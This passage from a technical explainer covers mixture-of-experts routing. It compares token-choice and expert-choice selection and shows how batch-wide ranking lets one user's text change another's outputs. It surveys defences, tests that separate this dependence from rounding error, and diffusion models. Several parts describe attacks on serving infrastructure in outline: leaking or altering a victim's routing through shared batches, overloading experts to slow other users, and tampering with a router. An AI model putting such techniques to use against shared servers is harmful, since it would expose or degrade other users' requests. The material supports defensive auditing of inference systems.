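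If Alice's token uses an expert only because Bob's token needs it, her output carries some information about his text. The quality of her answer also depends on who else is using the server. A request processed alone can't share experts with others, so each of its tokens gets only three. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the model scored 80.0% with sharing and 51.2% with three experts per token. Oncescu and colleagues suggest guaranteeing more experts when the batch is small, but don't specify the details.

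*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) fixes the number of experts for the whole batch and keeps those whose removal would change the layer's output most, based on the estimated change summed over all tokens. A token can therefore lose its highest-scoring expert if that expert contributes little to the other tokens' outputs. At one setting, Qwen3-30B ran 60% faster than normal and stayed within 0.4 points of its usual accuracy.

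He et al. propose bringing capacity limits back. In OLMoE, they found that the busiest expert could receive more than seven times the average load while the others waited. A limit made the expert layers 30% faster and reduced performance by 0.9%. As in image recognition, score order preserved quality better than batch order. With a capacity factor of 1.5, the average benchmark score was 63.1 for score order and 55.1 for batch order, compared with 64.0 for no limit. They call score order stable because shuffling the batch doesn't change the result, though replacing one of the texts still can.

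These are research methods, and their use in commercial services is unclear. Nobody seems to have tested how much an attacker could learn or change through them.

### Which defences work?

The table covers only the effect of routing on outputs. Timing and quantization need separate protection.

| Defence | Effect on the channel between users | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pools and buffers for each sequence | removes it | stricter quotas; ranking still depends on later tokens |
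| Token choice without dropping | removes it | delays when experts have uneven loads |
| Fixed cutoffs without a capacity limit | removes it | compute varies with the text |
| Random batch order | weakens it | very little |
| Larger shared buffers | weakens it; removes it if every expert can hold the whole batch | memory and wasted computation |
| Random sampling of experts | weakens it | tokens sometimes miss their best experts |

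Separate pools work only if every layer uses them. Yona and colleagues recommend independence between users, so several texts from the same user could share a pool. Fixed cutoffs also must not change while the server runs.

Shuffling the texts in a batch makes an attack less reliable. If an attacker controls seven of eight texts, the victim comes last in only one batch in eight on average, but an attacker who keeps trying will sometimes get that order. Shuffling doesn't affect competition by score, so in expert choice it changes only how ties are broken.

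Hayes and colleagues' search failed against random batch order, larger buffers and random sampling of experts, but they say none of these guarantees protection. For sensitive requests, they suggest running the model twice with different batch orders and investigating if the answers differ significantly. This doubles the computation for those requests.

Dropless computation protects the content of an answer but not how quickly it arrives, so an attacker can still try to slow down other users by overloading an expert. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) found that the delay depends on whether the overloaded experts are on the same device. Servers can move experts between devices, but they do so only about every ten minutes. In *Trigger the Straggler* (2026), an attacker had tampered with Mixtral's router so that certain texts overloaded chosen experts. The 99th-percentile wait for the first token of an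 answer rose to 1.43 times normal, and the server's total output fell to 0.86 times normal. Hardware can also leak information about routing, but the attacks in *MoEcho* (2025) require the attacker to run a program or virtual machine on the same physical server as the victim.

Batch-invariant software removes rounding differences by doing the arithmetic for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch, but it doesn't stop other requests from affecting routing. *Detent* (2026) explicitly assumes that each request's output mathematically depends only on its own input, which isn't true of expert choice across a batch. Batch-invariant software can also reduce throughput, which fell by 56% in a test in *LLM-42* (2026) when one of 11 requests needed repeatable output.

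An operator can check whether a model isolates users from one another before deploying it. Küchler and colleagues built a program that gives each user's input a numbered label and tracks the labels through every operation. For each value, it stores only the lowest and highest labels among the inputs that could have influenced it. If Alice's label is 1 and Bob's is 2, a value labeled 1 to 2 may mix their data. A model passes if every output carries only its own user's label.

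The program ran on 1,680 public model files. It proved that 361 keep users separate and found leakage in 269, all of it from quantization. The other 1,050 have no reported result, and the program doesn't yet support every operation. Each proof covers only the input sizes tested, so an operator has to repeat the check for every size the server will use.

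## How can the dependence be detected and told apart from rounding error?

An open-weight model run twice on the same input will often send a few tokens to different experts the second time. Either competition between tokens or rounding error can cause this. Rounding shifts each score only slightly, so it affects only tokens that were almost exactly at the cutoff. A different selection pool moves the cutoff, often by much more than rounding shifts a score, but leaves the scores unchanged in the first layer that ranks tokens.

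### What to look for in the code

The code usually shows which dependence to expect. For example, the expert-choice router in TensorFlow's Model Garden stores its scores in an array with separate axes for groups, tokens and experts. The softmax runs along the expert axis, as it would in token choice, but the program then swaps the last two axes and calls a top-k function, which finds the largest values along the last axis. That axis now holds tokens, so tokens compete with each other. Comments are less reliable than the axes. In the general class on which this router builds, a comment describes the task as finding "the top-k experts per token", although this router finds the top-k tokens per expert.

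The setting examples_per_group determines the pool. At the default of 1, each text is its own pool, so routing depends on future tokens but not on other texts in the batch. At 4, the program joins four consecutive texts into one pool, and at 0.5 it splits each text in two. The comments recommend groups of about 4,096 tokens, which would make four texts of 1,024 tokens compete.

The program calculates each expert's capacity as the usual k = c · N / E, where N is the number of tokens in the group, and rounds it to a whole number. With c = 1 and eight experts, a single new token would give each expert a capacity of 1/8, which rounds to zero, so no expert would process the token. According to a comment in the program, this kind of routing "should not be used in decoder blocks", the parts of a model that generate text.

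Padding can affect routing and is easy to overlook. Programs that process texts of different lengths together fill out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. The TensorFlow router receives the token vectors, the capacity and a training switch, but no indication of which tokens are padding, so padding tokens get scores and compete for places. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a setting for one model called router_ignore_padding_tokens, which is off by default. For the same model, it also lists an expert capacity, a separate capacity for evaluation and a switch for filling buffers in score order. Anyone who reruns a model needs to record such settings along with the weights.

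The program may take different branches in training and generation. The TensorFlow router ranks tokens in both modes, but it has separate capacity factors for training and evaluation, and in training it can add random noise to its input. A Mixture-of-Depths model may rank complete texts but switch to a predictor when it generates, so testers have to specify which branch a test covers. It also matters when the program records the routing. NVIDIA's documentation for Megatron Core describes token dropping as an optional step after top-k selection. A recording made between the two steps would include experts that never processed the token.

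### Three tests

It helps to first run exactly the same batch twice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a language model's forward pass normally gives results that are identical to the last bit when the whole batch is the same. If the results differ, the program may still be in training mode and adding noise.

The next step is to measure rounding error alone by changing something that affects the arithmetic but not the pool. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can change a model's answers. The GPU version is the safest of these to vary, because changing the batch size can change the pool, and so can changing the number of GPUs if each GPU ranks only its own tokens.

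The first test looks for future dependence by running a 2,048-token text twice, the second time with the last 1,024 tokens replaced by text on another subject. It compares the scores, selections and outputs for the shared first half only. Keeping the total length the same also keeps the capacity the same. Running the shared half alone is also useful, but a difference is harder to interpret because the TensorFlow formula would halve the number of places, while a program with a fixed 256 places would select twice the share of tokens.

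The second test looks for batch dependence. Run a text with one set of neighbours, then with others of the same length, then in a different row, and finally alone. With examples_per_group set to 4, the TensorFlow code stops with an error if the batch has only one text, which already shows that texts share a pool. In that code, moving a text from row 4 to row 5 puts it in a different pool, while moving it from row 1 to row 4 doesn't. Most matrix-multiplication libraries give a row the same result wherever it is in the batch, according to Thinking Machines Lab, so a change of row should cause little or no rounding difference. (One method, stream-k, is an exception.)

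The third test changes the amount of padding, for example by running a 300-token text padded to 512 tokens and then to 1,024. With eight experts and a capacity factor of 1, each expert's places rise from 64 to 128. If the padding scores low, the real tokens take all the places, and the average number of experts per real token doubles from 1.7 to 3.4. If the padding scores high for some expert, it can push real tokens out. The padding should go at the end of the text, because padding at the start can shift the positions of the real tokens.

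| Change | Causal selection without batch dependence | Ranking within a sequence | Ranking across a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different continuation | rounding only | earlier tokens near the cutoff flip | the same, but fewer of them in a large pool |
| Different neighbours | rounding only | rounding only | tokens near the cutoff flip |
| Different row | rounding only | rounding only | tokens flip if the text moves to another pool; otherwise only ties change |
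| More padding | rounding only | tokens flip if padding counts in the ranking or capacity | the same |

A token that gains or loses a place also gains or loses the whole output of an expert or block, which is usually a much larger change than rounding causes. In the first layer that ranks tokens, an expert-choice model should therefore show large changes at a few tokens and almost none elsewhere. The differences then spread to later positions through attention, and to later layers. In Mixture-of-Depths, they can spread within the same block, because other selected tokens may attend to the one that gained or lost its place.

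These results have to be interpreted separately for token-choice models with capacity limits. For example, if the program fills its buffers in batch order, moving a text to another row can change its routing.

### How far can rounding move a token?

A score's margin is its distance from the cutoff. A token flips when error shifts its score relative to the cutoff by more than this margin, in the direction of the cutoff. If rounding changes no score in the pool by more than ε, the cutoff moves by at most ε, so rounding can flip only tokens within 2ε of the cutoff.

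When k is fixed, flips come in pairs, because another token must enter the top k whenever one drops out. The pairs also distinguish kinds of routing, since in expert choice one token replaces another within the same expert, while in ordinary token choice one expert replaces another for the same token. With a stored cutoff, a token can flip alone.

Suppose a pool has 2,048 scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the top 256 get a place. The cutoff is then about 1.15 standard deviations above the mean, where the density of scores is 0.206 per unit. The expected number of tokens within 0.01 of the cutoff, on either side, is

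2,048 × 0.206 × 0.02 ≈ 8

Neighbouring scores near the cutoff are about 0.0024 apart on average. If rounding changes each score independently by a typical amount of 0.001, about one ranking in five will have a swap across the cutoff. With errors of 0.00001, about one in 400 will.

Low-precision number formats make ties common. Between 1 and 2, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can store only multiples of about 0.0078. If the program stores its scores in bfloat16, the last selected token shares its score with about three others on average. Raposo and colleagues' formula for Mixture-of-Depths does not cover scores equal to the cutoff, so the code determines which tied tokens get places. The TensorFlow router computes its scores with 32 bits, which avoids most exact ties, although the vectors it receives may already contain rounding errors.

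A different continuation has a much larger effect. Replacing the second half of this pool with unrelated tokens typically moves the cutoff by about 0.035. About six of the 1,024 shared tokens then flip, and in the first ranked layer they all flip in the same direction, losing places if the cutoff rises and gaining them if it falls. The offsetting flips are in the replaced half. Rounding can make some shared tokens gain places and others lose them.

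This gives a fairly strict test. If ε is the largest measured change in the shared tokens' scores in a layer, rounding in that layer can't explain flips by tokens that scored more than 2ε from the old cutoff. The comparison should use the earliest layer with a flip, because a flip there changes the scores in later layers by more than rounding would. These numbers also assume independent scores, so in real texts the cutoff probably moves further.

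In very large pools, a test that replaces only one neighbouring sequence can miss the dependence. Suppose 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens share a pool and each expert accepts one token in 16. Under the same assumptions, replacing one neighbour changes the tested sequence's selection in only about one expert in 20. Replacing all 255 changes an average of about 0.8 token selections per expert in that sequence. A tester can move the cutoff further by filling the other sequences with tokens that scored highly in an earlier run.

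Sun and colleagues summarise the difference between two recordings with a measure called weighted Jaccard. It divides the number of token, layer and expert combinations active in both recordings by the number active in at least one. If six of an expert's 256 tokens differ between the recordings, the result is 250/262, or 0.95. They used it to compare checkpoints of a model during training, but it works equally well for two runs of the same model. It doesn't show why the routing changed, so the margins are still necessary.

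### Rounding can change a lot of routing

The number of changed routing decisions alone is poor evidence of competition between tokens. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma et al., 2025) compared two programs running Qwen3-30B, a token-choice model. SGLang generated answers to 2,048 maths problems, and Megatron, a training program, then processed the same text. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Ma and colleagues attribute these changes to numerical differences, which matter most when two experts are nearly tied.

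These figures are at the upper end for rounding error, because the two programs do their arithmetic differently. Two runs of the same program on the same hardware should agree much more closely. The comparison is also within each token, so competition with other tokens doesn't cause the flips. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system, notes that such flips can occur independently for every token. They can't under expert choice, because each expert takes a fixed number of tokens and adding one removes another.

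Generated text is even less reliable evidence. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Because a tiny numerical difference can change the rest of the text, a tester should compare scores and selections on a fixed text.

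### What do batch-invariant kernels fix?

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step, whereas subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, may split a long sum differently when the batch is larger, and so round it differently.

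Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of additions in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which reduced speed by about 20%. For attention, it fixed the size of the pieces that the kernel splits a text into. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many requests the server has. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on this work.

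Batch-invariant kernels make each score independent of how much other text the program processes, but they don't change which scores it compares, because ranking is part of the model's mathematics. In the earlier example, the kernels keep Alice's score at exactly 0.5, but her token still loses its place when Bob's token scores 0.6. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same distinction using batch normalisation, an older technique that rescales each input using statistics from the whole batch. It attributes the variation in ordinary language models to rounding, not to information passing between requests.

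This makes the kernels useful for testing. If every operation in the model is batch-invariant, including in the router and the experts, then changing the neighbours or the continuation should leave a causal model's results exactly the same. Any flip in the first ranked layer must then come from the pool, the capacity or how the program breaks ties. The experts need particular care because, even in a token-choice model without dropping, different neighbours change how many tokens each expert processes, which can change the rounding in an ordinary kernel.

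### Saving and replaying the selection

Ma and colleagues developed a method for reinforcement learning that can also help locate a difference. In this kind of training, one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model. The first program saves a mask, a table of ones and zeros that records which experts processed each token. The second uses that mask instead of making its own selection, but calculates the weights of the experts from its current scores:

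g(i) = m(i) · e^s(i) / Σ m(j) · e^s(j)

Here m(i) is 1 if the mask includes expert i, s(i) is the current score before the softmax, and the sum runs over all experts j. With the saved mask, the divergence between the two programs' predictions fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075. An ordinary model of a different size had a divergence of 0.00064. Most of the extra divergence in the mixture-of-experts model therefore seems to come from the two programs choosing different experts.

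The formula needs a small change for expert choice because a token may have no expert, which would make the denominator zero. A simpler formula multiplies each expert's output by the model's usual weight and by the mask, without rescaling.

A replay test runs a text with one continuation and saves the selection. It then runs the same opening with a different continuation in three ways, applying the saved values to the shared tokens in every layer that ranks tokens.

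| Selection in the second run | What can still differ for the shared tokens |
|---|---|
| New ranking | selections, through the pool or rounding; outputs |
| Saved cutoffs | selections very close to the cutoff, through rounding or ties; outputs |
| Saved mask | outputs, through rounding only |

If the flips disappear with the saved cutoffs, they came from the pool. If some remain, their margins should be no larger than the rounding error. The saved mask removes both kinds of flip, so any large difference that remains must have another source, such as padding that the attention mask fails to hide. The same procedure works for a change of neighbours. One can also find the layer responsible by replaying the selection in all earlier layers and letting only one layer rank again.

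Researchers have used replay mainly to stabilise training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change of its kind for a model that sends each token to a single expert. In such a model, a flip replaces the token's entire expert output.

### What can't a replayed mask show?

Replaying a saved mask can produce a matching result even if the original selection wasn't causal. Suppose a ranking lets later words affect the routing of "very", as in the earlier example. A mask saved from the complete text contains that effect. If the program runs the text only up to "very" and replays the mask, it will reproduce the original prediction, including the hint from the later words. A test of how well a model predicts text should therefore never take its selection from such a mask.

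Replay also does not reproduce the whole computation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the vectors, scores and later layers can still differ after the mask has fixed the experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the training signal under replay, but its formulas assume no token dropping and apply only away from the points where the selection changes, so they leave out the flips that matter here.

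The recording can also be wrong. *T1* (2026), on training models to work in a computer terminal, warns that replay is only as good as the record. Caching is a particular risk for models that rank tokens. Ma and colleagues save masks with the key-value cache and reuse them when another request starts with the same text, reasoning that the router should make the same choices for the same opening. That is reasonable for token choice without capacity limits. But if the router ranks tokens over the complete text, a different continuation can require a different mask for the same opening, and reusing the old mask would hide the change that the first test is meant to find.

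## Where are these selectors used, and why do most language models avoid them?

Most language models with experts use token choice because they generate one token at a time, and expert choice would have to rank tokens that don't exist yet. Ranking is easier to justify when the whole input is available at once, as in image recognition. It also suits diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes. In those models, expert choice trains faster than token choice, mainly because each training step takes less time.

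### Why builders of language models pick token choice

*OLMoE* compares token-choice and expert-choice routing before adopting one, using two models with eight experts in every second layer. In one, each token picked two experts. In the other, each expert picked its tokens from the sequence with a capacity factor of 2, so a token again got two experts on average.

Token choice did better than expert choice on every reported benchmark after training on the same number of tokens. But expert choice ran about 20% faster, so it would have trained on about a fifth more text in the same time. The comparison doesn't show which model would do better after equal training time.

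Zhou and colleagues had found expert choice better than token choice. The OLMoE developers, who found the opposite, attribute the difference to their stronger version of token choice, which drops no tokens and uses a balancing penalty. Leakage is unlikely to explain why expert choice did worse. Benchmarks of this kind usually supply complete answers, and if the program ranked whole texts during the test, later tokens could only have helped expert choice.

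The released model uses token choice. Its developers may return to expert choice for a model that also reads images, since dropping a noisy piece of an image probably does less harm than dropping a word. Such a model would still need a predictor or a stored cutoff to write text, as MoMa did.

*Slicing and Dicing*, a study of more than 2,000 training runs, rejected expert choice without testing it. One reason was that expert choice gives tokens unequal amounts of computation and leaves some with no expert. An implementation could guarantee every token at least one expert, but that adds complexity. The other reason was future-token leakage.

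The study also suggests that builders would gain little from a riskier router. Load-balancing settings and shared experts mattered much less than the number and size of the experts. This evidence is only indirect, because all the models used token choice.

Open models seem to follow the same practice. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 families of open models released between January 2024 and October 2025, with a single number of active experts for each model. Llama 4 uses one routed expert per token, DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256, and Qwen3-Next uses ten of 512, each alongside a shared expert. These numbers fit token choice but don't prove it, because the number listed for an expert-choice model could be an average.

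Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* that autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, "universally" use token choice, and they name Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 among others. This isn't true of all research models, since MoMa is autoregressive and uses expert choice. For downloadable models, the claim matches the other evidence, including the 2026 report on ZAYA1-8B, a model that sends each token to a single expert.

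Much less is public about closed models. *OLMoE* counts Gemini 1.5 among the models with experts and says GPT-4 reportedly has them too. This doesn't show how either model assigns tokens or whether tokens from different requests compete.

### Encoders and image models

An encoder has its whole input available, so ranking the input tokens can't reveal the words the decoder has to generate. According to *OLMoE*, Komatsuzaki and colleagues used expert choice in encoder–decoder models when they converted dense transformers into mixture-of-experts models. But if the encoder ranks tokens from several documents together, one document can still change how the model processes another.

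In image-recognition tests by Liu and colleagues, expert choice generally beat token choice, and soft mixture of experts generally beat both for the same amount of computation. Soft mixture of experts gives each place in an expert a weighted mixture of the tokens in the pool rather than a selected token, so each token's output can depend on every other token in the pool.

The vision results therefore favour letting tokens affect one another, but not ranking in particular. In a model that writes text, such mixtures would make the computation at earlier positions depend directly on later tokens. Liu and colleagues define their routers over a minibatch, a group of tokens that the layer processes together. If that group covers several images, the result for one image can depend on the others.

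Mixture-of-Depths also works for images, and there the router needs no parameters of its own. Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, score each patch by how much attention it received in the previous layer:

r(i) = (1 / (H · N)) · Σ a(h, j, i)

Here a(h, j, i) is the weight that patch j gives to patch i in attention head h, one of H sets of attention weights computed in parallel. The sum runs over all heads and all N patches. The cutoff is a percentile of the scores within one image, so other images don't affect the selection. Unlike the original Mixture-of-Depths, the program doesn't multiply the block's output by the score. There is no router to train, and a pretrained model's outputs change less when it starts skipping patches. One mid-sized model reached 78% accuracy on ImageNet before any further training.

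The table gives ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, where every second block processes half of the patches. The ordinary models have fewer layers so that they use about the same amount of computation.

| Model | Ordinary, fewer layers | Learned router | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 71.1% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 78.0% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| ViT-Base | 79.3% | 79.5% | 80.4% |
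| ViT-Large | 80.3% | 82.0% | 82.8% |

With a learned router, the two smaller models did worse than the ordinary ones. With routing based on attention scores, all four did better. Models routed by attention scores also beat the ordinary ones when only an eighth of the patches passed through, but the routed versions of DeiT-Small and ViT-Base used 11–13% more computation, so those comparisons were uneven.

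This router would be poorly suited to a model that generates text from left to right. With a causal mask, a token receives attention only from itself and later tokens, so its score would come almost entirely from text that doesn't exist yet. The newest token's score would include only the attention it gives itself. A fixed cutoff wouldn't help, because the score would still depend on later tokens.

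### Expert choice in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks. At each step, it predicts all the blanks and fills in some of them. Attention runs in both directions, and every step processes the full sequence. An expert can therefore rank all the tokens during generation as it did in training, without a predictor or a stored cutoff.

Existing models of this kind had nevertheless used token choice, carried over from autoregressive models. Zhang and colleagues trained versions that differed only in their routing. Each had 16 layers, 64 routed experts and two shared experts. The table shows how quickly each reached a training loss of 3.75. Speed is in trillions of operations per second per GPU.

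| Routing | Speed | Hours to reach the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | 52.1 | 10.6 |
| Token choice, no capacity limit, no balancing penalty | 44.4 | 18.1 |
| Token choice, capacity factor 1 | 35.4 | 15 |
| Token choice, capacity factor 1.25 | 27.0 | 19 |
| Token choice, capacity factor 1.5 | 25.9 | 20 |
| Token choice, no capacity limit, with penalty | 24.9 | 20.7 |

Expert choice trains about 1.4 times as fast as the fastest version of token choice. The paper's headline claim that it trains twice as fast is true only in comparison with the slower versions.

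Adding a balancing penalty, which is meant to even out the experts' loads, cut the speed of dropless token choice from 44.4 to 24.9. Zhang and colleagues say that the penalty made the imbalance worse across the whole system, but they don't adequately explain why. It is safer to compare expert choice with the fastest version of token choice. Expert choice is 17% faster than that version, close to the 20% lead in *OLMoE*.

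Dropless token choice reached the target loss in 50,600 steps with the penalty and 78,600 without it. Expert choice needed about 54,000, if steps per hour are proportional to the speeds in the table. Token choice with the penalty therefore made at least as much progress per step, which agrees with *OLMoE*. Zhang and colleagues call expert choice "strictly superior", which these runs support for training time but not for progress per step.

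### Spending more on some steps than on others

The task changes as a diffusion model fills in the text. Early on, most tokens are blanks and there is little context, whereas near the end almost everything is visible. Zhang and colleagues made each expert's capacity depend on r, the fraction of tokens that are still blank:

k(r) = k_min + (k_max − k_min) · s(r)

Here k is the average number of experts per token, and s(r) is a schedule between 0 and 1. The best schedule is s(r) = 1 − r. With k_min = 8 and k_max = 32, a token gets about 10 experts on average when 90% of the text is blank and about 30 when 10% is. The average over all values of r is 20, the same as in a model with constant capacity.

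Of six schedules tested on models with 512 experts, the best lowered perplexity from 37.1, the result with constant capacity, to 36.5. The other five did slightly worse than constant capacity, at 37.2 to 37.6. One of those five, like the best schedule, gave more computation to nearly complete texts, so the general advice to do this rests largely on a single schedule.

That schedule also helped a larger model, with eight billion parameters, about one billion of them active for each token. Perplexity fell by less than 1%, from 19.34 to 19.18, and scores on two sets of questions were higher at every checkpoint. Each version had only one training run.

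To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues measured how fast the loss fell, in percentage terms, at different stages of filling in. It fell six to eight times as fast on texts with less than a quarter of their tokens blank as on texts with more than three quarters blank. Elsewhere they report more than 10 times, and up to about 20. They suggest that extra computation helps more where the model is learning faster. But they acknowledge that the same absolute drop is a larger percentage of a lower starting loss. The rates were also nearly identical under the best schedule and under the similar one that failed to beat constant capacity, so the rates can't explain why only one of the two helped.

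Varying the computation between steps doesn't require expert choice either. A token-choice program could send each token to two experts at one step and 14 at another. Expert choice adds an equal load for every expert at each step. The study compared schedules only within expert choice, so it doesn't show how much the equal load helps.

### Tokens that no routed expert selects

Even with eight experts per token on average, some tokens in the larger model got no routed expert. The share was 20–32% in the first layer. With constant capacity, it was below 1.1% in most middle layers and averaged 2.7% over all layers. The varying schedule raised the average to 8.0% because capacity fell to two experts per token when most of the text was blank.

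Zhang and colleagues suspect that the first router hasn't developed strong preferences. Another possible cause is that all blanks enter the model as the same vector. After only one round of attention, their scores may still be similar, so an expert selects or skips many of them together.

The two shared experts still process these tokens, as they do every token in every layer. With constant capacity, fewer than 1.1% of tokens can miss the routed experts in every layer, because at least one layer misses less than that share. A model without shared experts would have less protection against leaving tokens unprocessed.

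### Converting a finished model

Zhang and colleagues also converted LLaDA-MoE, a diffusion language model trained with token choice, to expert choice. They kept the router's learned weights and changed only the direction of the ranking, so that tokens were ranked for each expert instead of experts for each token. The model then solved 38% of the HumanEval programming tasks, down from 42%, but fine-tuning more than made up the loss.

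Across four tests of programming, maths and medical knowledge, the fine-tuned expert-choice model averaged 53.6% with constant capacity and 54.9% with the varying schedule. Four token-choice models averaged between 52.2% and 53.8%, so expert choice with constant capacity was no better than the best of them. These averages use each model's best scores during fine-tuning, and on HumanEval a difference of 1.6 points amounts to only two or three tasks.

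The gain in speed is clearer. The tests took an average of 962 seconds with expert choice and constant capacity, compared with 1,181 to 1,324 with token choice. Expert choice also made memory use more even. In a separate test with a 16-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, it used the same amount of memory on every GPU, while token choice used 70.3 GB on one and about 58 to 64 GB on the others.

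### Other users' texts can still compete

Bidirectional attention justifies letting a token's routing depend on later tokens in the same text, but not on another person's text. If a server ranks Alice's and Bob's texts together, Bob's tokens can still displace Alice's.

The varying schedule also creates a practical problem, because Alice's text may be nearly complete while Bob's is still mostly blank, and the two then need different capacities. Giving each sequence its own pool solves both problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that expert choice works with a single sequence, since every expert can still fill its places from that sequence's tokens. Image generators can similarly use one pool per image, although a model trained on larger pools may need an added component, such as DiffMoE's predictor, to work that way.

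Some diffusion language models finish one block of text before starting the next, so the tokens within a block are available together, but those in later blocks aren't. Zhang and colleagues propose expert choice within each block and token choice across blocks, but leave the design to future work. Ranking only the current block's tokens would keep later blocks from affecting earlier ones. But a model trained to select from whole sequences would then have to select from much smaller pools, the same kind of mismatch as in autoregressive models.

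### What does ranking still offer?

Even loads are the best-supported advantage of these selectors. Autoregressive models get this benefit mostly during training, because a predictor or a stored cutoff replaces the ranking afterwards. Diffusion models still use the ranking when they generate, so their loads stay even.

Ranking also fixes each expert's load in advance, which token choice can match only by limiting capacity and dropping tokens. *Slicing and Dicing* found a small, consistent gain from not dropping tokens, except with 1,024 experts, where dropping made little difference. Expert choice has a related drawback because it leaves some tokens without a routed expert.

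Models no longer need to rank tokens to give them uneven amounts of computation, since null experts and stored cutoffs also do this. Bias balancing can even out average loads across experts. These methods need tuning of their own. In *Slicing and Dicing*, the usual bias adjustment of 0.001 per training step hurt models with 512 or more experts, possibly because it was too coarse. But the methods work the same way in training and generation, so using them in an autoregressive model sacrifices little apart from training speed.
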